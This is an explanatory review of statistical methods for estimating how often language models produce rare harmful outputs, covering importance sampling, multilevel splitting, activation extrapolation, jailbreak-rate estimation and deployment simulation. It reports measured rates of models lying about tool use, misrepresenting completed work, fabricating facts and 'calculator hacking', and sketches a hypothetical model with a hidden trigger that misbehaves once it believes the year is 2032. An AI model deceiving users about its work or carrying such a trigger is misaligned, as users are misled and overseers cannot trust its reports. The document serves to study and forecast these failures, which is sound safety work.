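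Suppose there are 100 walkers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 96 have ordinary beginnings that never lead to harm, and four have suspicious beginnings that lead to a harmful answer 10% of the time. The program puts the two groups in separate bins and gives each bin 50 walkers, which share the bin's weight equally. The ordinary ones now weigh 0.96/50 = 0.0192 each and the suspicious ones 0.04/50 = 0.0008. About five of the 50 suspicious walkers will give a harmful answer, so the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004, or 0.4%. A naive sample of 100 responses would contain 0.4 harmful answers on average, and matching the precision of this single round of splitting would take more than 500 naive responses.

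### Why any bins give the right average

Take a walker of weight *w* in a bin with total weight *W*, and suppose the program gives that bin *n* places. It fills each place by drawing one of the bin's walkers at random, with probability proportional to weight, so this walker gets each place with probability *w*/*W*. Each place carries a weight of *W*/*n*. The expected weight that the walker passes on is therefore

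*n* × (*w*/*W*) × (*W*/*n*) = *w*,

which is exactly what it had before. Since every token also comes from the target model, the estimate is right on average for any choice of bins, even random ones.

The bins do affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. For a large number of walkers *N*, Liu and colleagues show that each bin at each checkpoint adds roughly

(1/*N*) × (π²/α) × (*U* + *V*)

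to the variance. Here π is the share of all responses that would naturally fall in the bin, and α is the share of walkers the program gives it. *V* measures how much the beginnings in the bin differ in their chance of ending in failure, and *U* measures how much that chance is likely to change before the next checkpoint. Good bins group beginnings with similar prospects, which makes *V* small, and put extra walkers where the outcome is most uncertain. With uninformative bins, the copying and dropping only add noise, and the method does worse than naive sampling.

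Nobody knows each beginning's chance of failure, so Liu and colleagues sort beginnings using two other signals, neither of which requires any training. They group early beginnings by the model's internal activations, which can carry information about where a response is heading, because the first few tokens of a toxic story may contain nothing toxic for a judge to detect. Later on, they switch to the judge's score for the unfinished response.

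### What Weighted Ensemble gained

The rarest event with a reported gain was a toxic continuation, written by the 33-million-parameter model TinyStories-33M, of a children's story. Its estimated probability was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million naive samples. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 responses. With the best of the reported bins, the method needed about half as many samples as naive sampling for the same precision, a gain of 2.2. Another choice of activations gave no gain. The method needed 2.6 times as many samples as naive sampling when the bins used only the judge's score, and more than five times as many when the bins were random.

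Even with a gain of 2.2, single runs were very imprecise, with a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability. Liu and colleagues also report that the average of their estimates for the activation-based bins was within 1% to 4% of the reference. This is partly luck, because the reference rests on only 13 failures and so has a typical error of about 28%. The importance sampling method that steers the target's activations did worse in this comparison. The spread of its estimates implies a gain of about 0.6, far below the 10- to 20-fold saving its developers found on other tasks, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the model and the event.

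The larger test used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with about 1,000 responses per run. The table shows the average of five runs, with their standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the standard deviation that naive sampling would have with the same number of responses.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 naive samples | Weighted Ensemble | Naive sampling's expected spread |
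|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% (0.52) | 0.50 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% (0.76) | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% (0.07) | 0.16 |

On all three requests, Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference than the two importance sampling methods. It showed no advantage over naive sampling on the first two, where failures are common enough to count directly. For illegal goods, its spread was less than half of what naive sampling would give, although five runs are too few to measure spread well.

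The samples also remain useful if the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Weighted Ensemble, with its best bins, estimated 28.5 from its old samples. The steering method estimated 12.1 from its own, because its proposal model had concentrated on the narrower set of failures. This matters because developers revise their safety policies and may want to know how often a model would have broken the new rules.

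### Rewriting one response many times

Dorman and colleagues use a different method to reach the tail. Their program starts with one complete response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version has a more extreme score, the program keeps it. If the score is less extreme by an amount *d*, the program keeps the new version with probability e^(−λ*d*) and otherwise goes back to the old one. λ sets the strength of the bias toward extreme scores. With λ = 0.5, the program accepts a version that is two points less extreme 37% of the time.

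If this Markov chain runs for long enough, it visits each response in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by e^(λ × score). Since the extra factor is known up to a constant, the program can remove it afterwards, as in importance sampling. The stages are ten increasing strengths of bias, and each starts where the previous one finished. The program uses the overlap between neighbouring strengths to work out the missing constants and combine all the samples.

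They applied the method to the small story model that they had also sampled naively, using a readability formula as the score. With about the same number of generated tokens, the chains reached parts of the tail that none of the 4.2 million naive samples had reached. The extreme texts were unsophisticated. One introduces a character called "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such repetition a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like it appears in its training stories.

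Strongly biased chains often got stuck in this kind of text, because almost any new ending would give a less extreme score. Beginnings are particularly hard to change, because a cut near the start removes nearly everything that made the score extreme, and the program usually rejects the result. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full size. Dorman and colleagues had no independent values to check these estimates against, and they conclude only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

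Yang and colleagues had such values for their single-word events, and tried the method on five of them with GPT-2 Small. They used the word's average log-probability as the score, which also guides training in Iterative Unalignment. The estimate was accurate for a word with a probability of 6 in 10,000, and about a third too low for one with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. For the three rarer words, with probabilities from 1.8 in a million down to 1.4 in 100 million, the chains never produced the word in 128,000 responses, so the estimate was zero. The chains can pass the standard convergence check even then. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were correct to within a factor of about 1.5 for all five words and took less computing time.

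In the two successful cases, the bias made the word only about two and six times as common, far too little to help with a one-in-a-million event. Yang and colleagues used the same biases for every word. Stronger or better-chosen biases might reach rarer words, but the chains could get stuck. The test therefore covers only one set-up of the method, but it shows that the chains can fail without warning.

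### Staged sampling of prompts through an API

Weighted Ensemble's best results required access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method for estimating how often prompts from a specified source produce an extreme reply. It requires only sending prompts and reading replies.

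Subset simulation works by making small random changes, which is easy with numbers and awkward with text. RARETRAP therefore represents each prompt as a list of 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve. It turns them into text with the help of a *surrogate*, a second language model whose only role is to supply its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, the program calculates a point

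*e* = μ + *C*^(1/2) *QRz*,

where *z* is the list of 200 numbers, μ is the average token embedding and *C* describes how the embeddings vary around it. *Q* and *R* are matrices that the program draws at random once and then keeps fixed, with a different *R* for each position. The program picks the token whose embedding is nearest to each point, joins the 40 tokens into a prompt and sends it to the target. A small change to *z* usually moves the points only slightly and so replaces only some of the tokens.

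Eshra and colleagues studied outputs of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, both of which waste computing power. They measured repetition by the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. The length and repetition scores both rise gradually, which suits staged sampling. The open models always chose their most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

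The program first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them trigger the behaviour, it reports the share that did and stops. Otherwise it expands the sample to 1,000, keeps the most extreme 100 and generates 900 more prompts for each further stage. The paper's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to common behaviours, for which the method is just naive sampling. The program stopped at 200 prompts in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The other 24 took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

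In the test of Qwen3-14B that used the model's own embeddings as the surrogate, one reply in ten exceeded 440 tokens, and one in ten of those exceeded 645. About a third of the replies longer than 645 tokens also exceeded 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated failure rate of 0.33%, from 2,800 evaluations. The same number of naive samples would have contained about nine failures, so the stages were helpful here but not essential.

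With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open models, the estimated rate of over-long replies ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For the two commercial models, with reasoning effort set high, the estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's over-long replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't reflect the models alone.

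These figures do not show how often the failures occur in real use. People do not write prompts by picking the tokens nearest to random points, and the results depend heavily on the surrogate. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the Nemotron Nano 9B model's own embeddings with those of Qwen3-0.6B, Nemotron's rate of over-long replies fell from 55% to 0.9%. They write that the probabilities should be read "as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer could use them to compare two models on the same prompts, or to check whether a fix has worked.

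They also compared RARETRAP with naive sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In every case, the average estimate was within the naive sample's 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons. Ties can also cause errors. If many replies have exactly the same length, no threshold will separate the top 10%, and the program does not currently correct for this.

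### Learning a score from examples

Length and repetition are easy to measure, but there is no natural scale for how close a reply is to helping someone make a weapon. Wang and colleagues propose learning one from examples of failures and normal cases. Their method, SCARCE, represents each example as a point in a neural network's internal space and scores new samples by how near they are to the region where the failures lie.

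They first tested it on an image classifier, measuring how often slight changes to a picture of a handwritten digit led to a different answer. The true rate was 0.40%. Their five best learned scores all estimated 0.40%, while ordinary subset simulation estimated 0.96%, 2.4 times the true rate. They attribute that error to badly placed thresholds, which made subset simulation count too many cases as failures.

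The test on jailbreaks is harder to interpret. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, another model wrote the attacks, and the score came from the activations of the judge, Llama Guard. High-scoring responses are not always real jailbreaks, so the method applies a correction:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. The best estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

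The jailbreaks in this test were also not hard to find, since the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues made the event rare by assuming that only a small share of users, such as one in 1,000, are attackers. Measuring recall requires a representative collection of failures, which a developer won't have when failures are truly rare. The correction also doesn't carry over between types of attack. On a second type, the error was about 42% with the original correction and 3% with a new one fitted to examples of that type.

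If the pass rate at each stage is not overestimated on average, SCARCE's estimate is mathematically guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be at most 20 times the true value for the thresholds used. There is no matching limit on underestimation, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### Failures with no warning signs

All these methods depend on a score that changes before the failure occurs. If the only score is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, there is no intermediate threshold to set, so reaching the first stage is as hard as reaching the failure itself. Dorman and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, their chains don't work with a yes-or-no score.

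For any failure, the ideal score is the probability that the response will end in that failure, given what the model has written so far. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this score equals the elicitation probability, so anyone who could calculate it would already know the probability they were trying to estimate. A program could try to learn the score from past responses, but these contain almost no failures.

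A substitute score, such as the number of suspicious words in a response, can work if failures build up gradually. But if the earlier text does not affect the model's chance of taking a step that causes failure, every partial response is equally likely to fail, and no way of ranking them can do better than naive sampling.

A substitute that reflects only some of the ways a model fails causes the same problem as a missed path in importance sampling. In the example with 100 walkers, the ordinary beginnings never led to harm. Suppose instead that one in 10,000 of them did, which would raise the true rate from 0.4% to about 0.41%. Nearly every run would miss these failures. About one run in 200 would catch one, and that single walker would add 1.9 percentage points to the estimate, making it more than five times the true rate.

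## Estimating rare outputs over random inputs, from text search and internal activations

Most of the sampling methods so far fix a prompt and look for unusual responses to it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the opposite case at the Alignment Research Center, which works mostly on theory. Their model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the input is random. They use the term *low probability estimation* for estimating how often a random input produces one particular rare token.

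### A random input and a fixed model

Let *D* be a formally specified distribution of inputs, *M* the model and *t* the target token. The quantity to estimate is

P(*M*(*x*) = *t*), for an input *x* drawn from *D*.

Each input either produces the token or doesn't, so its elicitation probability is 1 or 0, and the probability being estimated is the share of inputs that produce the token.

Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, in which every token is independent of the others. One kind consists of hexadecimal digits, another of Python code tokens ending in a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

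Each method could use about as much computing power as 65,536 forward passes (single runs of an input through the model). In that many runs on random inputs, even a token with a one-in-100,000 chance of being the output would appear less than once on average. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs.

### Searching for text that triggers the token

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs: they draw text from a distribution that favours the target token, then reweight it.

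*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately. It uses gradients, which give a linear approximation of how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at that position. Averaging these over many inputs gives a score *s* for every token at every position, and the new probability is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(*s*/*T*).

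The constant *T* controls how far the search departs from the original text. If one token's score exceeds another's by 2*T*, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4.

ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the input match. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can represent them because it scores the whole input by the target's logit. It runs a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, and it uses gradients to propose replacements, a method adapted from the jailbreak-writing algorithm greedy coordinate gradient. Over time, the chain samples each input in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(logit/*T*).

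Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, that these searches must not converge on a tiny subset of the triggering inputs, whereas a jailbreaker needs only one input that works.

### Reading the tail off the activations

The other family, *activation extrapolation*, runs ordinary random inputs through the model, fits a distribution to the internal activations or logits they produce, and calculates how often that distribution would yield the target token. It doesn't need to find an input that triggers the token.

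The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit for each input. It fits a normal distribution to these differences and uses it to estimate the probability that the target has the highest logit. The tails of the real distribution fit the normal curve poorly, and the method did little better than a constant guess.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It starts with the activation (a list of 512 numbers in these models) just before the model calculates its logits, and proceeds as follows.

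1. Collect *n* activations from random inputs and change coordinates so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
3. Split each activation into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
4. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including those from different inputs, and report the share of the *n*² combinations that would produce the target.

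With 65,536 activations there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs used to compute the reference values. For a given *b*, the program solves a set of linear inequalities to find which values of *a* would make the model output the target, then uses a sorted list to count how many fall in that range, so it doesn't have to check each combination.

Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when both parts of the activation are unusually high. Among 10,000 inputs, 20 have a high *a* and 30 have a high *b*, but none has both, so naive sampling estimates the probability as zero. QLD finds 20 × 30 = 600 successes among 100 million combinations, an estimate of 6 in a million. This is correct if the two parts are independent. The true probability is zero if a high *a* rules out a high *b*, and higher than 6 in a million if they tend to occur together. Whitening removes correlation, but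 uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at their extremes.

In the original comparison, both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat the bell-curve method. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results varied considerably between kinds of text.

### Training against failures that nobody has triggered

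Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because they wanted to use the estimates in training. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, a developer can adjust the parameters to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the project, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, explains that doing this with a search method is essentially adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the failure and train the model on them. With activation extrapolation, developers could make a failure less likely even when nobody has found an input that causes it.

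Inputs that produce a rare output can be practically impossible to find, even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of its input, no feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

In an example from Hilton that is closer to the real concern, a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. They could instead randomise the details they cannot get right, so that a few combinations might be convincing. If three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, a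 method that examined the model's internal structure could detect the danger without testers having to find an input that activates all three.

An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution would be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has a similar difficulty, because it also requires plausible situations. The comparison is fair, but the difficulty remains, because the estimate covers only failures that have some probability under the chosen distribution.

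QLD is also far from handling the 2032 example. It examines only the last layer and recombines activations that random inputs have already produced, so it gets no useful information if none of those activations affects the relevant neurons. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers, but accepts that even these might have to be given the location of a hidden trigger. Training could also lower an estimate without lowering the true probability, for instance by making the two parts of the activation depend on each other in ways that QLD ignores.

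### Estimates of zero and how to score them

For the rarest tokens, the search methods often find no triggering input within their budget. Every term in the average is then zero, and so is the estimate. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

*r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* = true probability / estimate,

which is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they first passed each method's estimates *x* through a fitted curve, *ax*ᶜ + *b*. An estimate of zero then becomes *b*, and the fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to minimise the loss.

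The fit requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore propose a loss that can score raw estimates, including zeros. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, their *Shifted-Power Bregman loss* is

*q*^(α−2) × the integral from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*)/(*t* + ε)^α d*t*.

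The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when *p* is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same however rare the token is. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are equal at α = 1.5. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

| Size of error | α = 1.5, either direction | α = 2, estimate too low | α = 2, estimate too high |
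|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 16 | 94 | 3.6 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 59 | 992 | 5.9 |

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion token and 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 token. The exact scores of methods that often return zero therefore mean little.

### Staged sampling in activation space

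Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator, *GA-AMLS*, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations that QLD uses. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so it reaches zero when the target's logit matches the highest of the others. The program keeps the top 40% of 2,000 activations at each stage, so reaching a one-in-a-billion token takes about 23 stages (0.4²³ is roughly one in a billion).

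Between stages, the program randomly changes the surviving activations while keeping them in realistic proportions, which requires a model of how activations are distributed. The program models each whitened coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. The weight of the tails can greatly affect the estimates for some kinds of text. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal text, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a bell curve, compared with 8% (one token) with the default setting and none with still heavier tails. Like QLD, the default version treats the coordinates as independent.

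Repeating a run would not reveal these errors, because five runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. The typical spread of errors between tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and text.

### Why the ranking reverses

The table shows the average losses for raw estimates. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the original QLD program, which improved its results.

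| Layers | Penalty | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symmetric (α = 1.5) | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | Symmetric | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | Symmetric | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | Underestimates cost more | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | Underestimates cost more | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

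The search methods, which won the original comparison, now come last because their estimates of zero are not corrected. The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS depends on the penalty. With symmetric penalties, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and text. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD had the lower loss in all 24.

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more between tokens, and some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low is penalised about as much as 170 estimates that are 1,000 times too high, so a few large underestimates can determine the average penalty. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer estimates that tend to be too high, while one with limited time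 to investigate alarms may prefer the less biased method.

Neither method's raw estimates are accurate enough yet to make this choice very meaningful. A tester who ignored the model and answered "one in ten million" for every token would be within a factor of 100 of every true probability. The symmetric penalty for that answer could never exceed about 16, which is less than any average in the table. With α = 2, the penalty for always answering "one in a million" could never exceed 6.7, again less than any average. These guesses rely on knowing the range of the chosen tokens' probabilities. The methods' estimates do contain information that a constant lacks, since both the search methods and QLD beat the best constant after Wu and Hilton's fit, but that fit required the true probabilities.

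GA-AMLS also requires a lot of computation. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 1.3 for QLD once the activations had been collected. For each token, it used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS, enough for roughly eight million ordinary forward passes. Naive sampling can count every token in the same sample, whereas GA-AMLS starts again for each. Estimating all 256 tokens for one kind of text therefore takes as many operations as about two billion naive samples, half the number used to compute the reference values. GA-AMLS does better in this comparison when measured by running time.

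The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. For tokens with a probability of one in a billion, they are based on about four occurrences and have a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu grouped the tokens by rarity, GA-AMLS kept its advantage under the symmetric penalty in groups with more reliable reference values. QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models for tokens more common than about one in two million.

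### Estimates without any samples

The Alignment Research Center has since moved to simpler networks, where it can prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their *cumulants* (means, covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve) and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

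The algorithm estimated the probability of a rare event, an output above a threshold, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Naive sampling with the same budget would have a 99% chance of finding no such event.

They also used estimates of this kind to train a small network, with the aim of imitating a slightly larger random network rather than removing a rare failure. This was a little less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights stopped being random. The algorithm doesn't account for the structure a network gains in training, and how to do so remains an open problem.

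### Searching over inputs to larger models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) have already applied importance sampling over inputs to larger models and complete answers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned the names and numbers in school mathematics problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same version was wrong.

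The failures were concentrated on particular input values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a fraction was 2/7. In a different problem, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

Kim and colleagues use this in the cross-entropy method. The program samples versions of a problem, checks which ones fail, makes the values that appear in failures more likely, and repeats these steps. It then draws a final sample and reweights it. It adjusts each variable separately, as ITGIS does, and mixes in some of the original distribution to limit how large the weights can become.

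In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than naive sampling for the same precision. This reduction grows as failures become more concentrated. For one problem with Qwen, it rose from 3.7 times with majority voting over four answers to 16 times with voting over 16, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones. On the same problem, the method estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen, although the two models had looked equally good.

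These failure rates are well above the 0.001% that "five nines" implies. The program updates its sampling distribution only from failures it has already sampled, so a round without failures leaves the distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The method therefore measures moderately rare failures with fewer samples, but doesn't solve the problem that led Wu and Hilton to look at activations.

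### The distance to a deployed assistant

The tokens in real prompts are not independent of each other. ITGIS depends on that independence, and MHIS would need adapting to work without it. QLD could use inputs from any source, including real conversations, because it only needs the activations they produce. However, it also assumes that *a* and *b* are independent, which may or may not be reasonable for those inputs.

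The restriction to one token is more serious. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a particular token could block it with a filter, and that the failures people fear involve long responses or actions in the outside world. The formal problem covers such cases in principle. For example, the event could be a second model ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether the target's code contains a bug. But QLD would then have to extrapolate from the second model's activations on ordinary code, and Wu and Hilton did not test whether that works.

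Parulekar and Liu's evidence comes from the same models with one to four layers, and they say their estimator is untested at modern scale. They also warn that some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text, so it may count failures that no user could cause.

A listener objected that real threats would be complex and interactive. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle whole sequences of sampled tokens, and perhaps programs the model runs along the way, which he said "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

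## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

Nobody can specify the messages people send to a chatbot as exactly as Wu and Hilton could specify their random inputs, but a developer with a model already in use has a record of those messages. In *deployment simulation*, the developer takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has an unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies contain misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers published a forerunner of the method in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues described the method in full in June 2026. Their study is the main one comparing forecasts of rare behaviour with what happened after release.

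### The five steps

The *conversation prefix* is the part of a past conversation that stays fixed, up to and including a user's message. The procedure below uses an old model *Y* and an unreleased model *X*.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep the prefix that ends with each one and discard the rest.
2. Have *X* write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
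3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any such behaviours to the list, fix the judge's instructions for every category, and calculate the share of replies that the judge flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge and instructions to *X*'s real conversations, and compare.

Replaying conversations is naive sampling with one response per prompt. The forecast estimates the new model *X*'s average elicitation probability over prefixes from the old model *Y*'s conversations. The true rate after release is *X*'s average over prefixes from its own conversations. The two averages are equal if people use *X* as they used *Y* and the simulated conditions match the real ones. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

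If the judge flags 50 of 200,000 new replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000, with a typical chance error of 14%. Williams and colleagues calculate the rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of flagged replies and *N* is the total number of replies, so that a category with no flagged replies still gets a forecast above zero.

Only one reply in each conversation is new, so the simulation doesn't show how users would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

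### Whose conversations

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, all from 12 to 26 March, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Software removed account details and identifying information from the conversations before the study used them.

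The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies build on the models. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software could not process. Both the forecasts and the outcomes exclude these conversations, so comparing them doesn't show how accurate the method would be for a company's customer-service bot, for example.

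GPT-5 Thinking judged 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover deception and related problems, such as inventing a tool's results. For these nine, the judge also read the model's reasoning.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the error as a factor, first for the simulation and then for the guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

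| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
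| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, correctly forecasting that the rate would triple. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

Across all 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater.

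These figures sound better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast is useful to a developer mainly when it shows what will change. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation is 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's observed rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is a factor of 1.5 with both methods.

### Predicting what will change

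OpenAI already had another indicator for nine categories of harmful content, its *Challenging Prompts* tests, which use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A model that does worse on these tests might also do worse in public use. Williams and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. There were 27 changes across the nine categories and three releases, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5.

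| | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large changes | 12 right | 7 right |
| 14 smaller changes | 8 right | 9 right |

On the smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance. Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed were in extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation got nine of the ten large changes right and the difficult prompts got seven. Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively.

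To predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels errors that affect both. For example, the simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a similar proportion.

The simulation also had a smaller error than the no-change guess in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the no-change guess is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed, and a developer cannot identify those categories before release. A developer can see in advance which forecasts differ from the old model's known rate. Eight of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them.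 In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose.

### What the registered tests found

Williams and colleagues had committed themselves in advance to two statistical tests for GPT-5.4: whether the simulation beat the no-change guess across all 20 categories, and whether it beat Challenging Prompts across the nine it covers. They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the observed share *q*:

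loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

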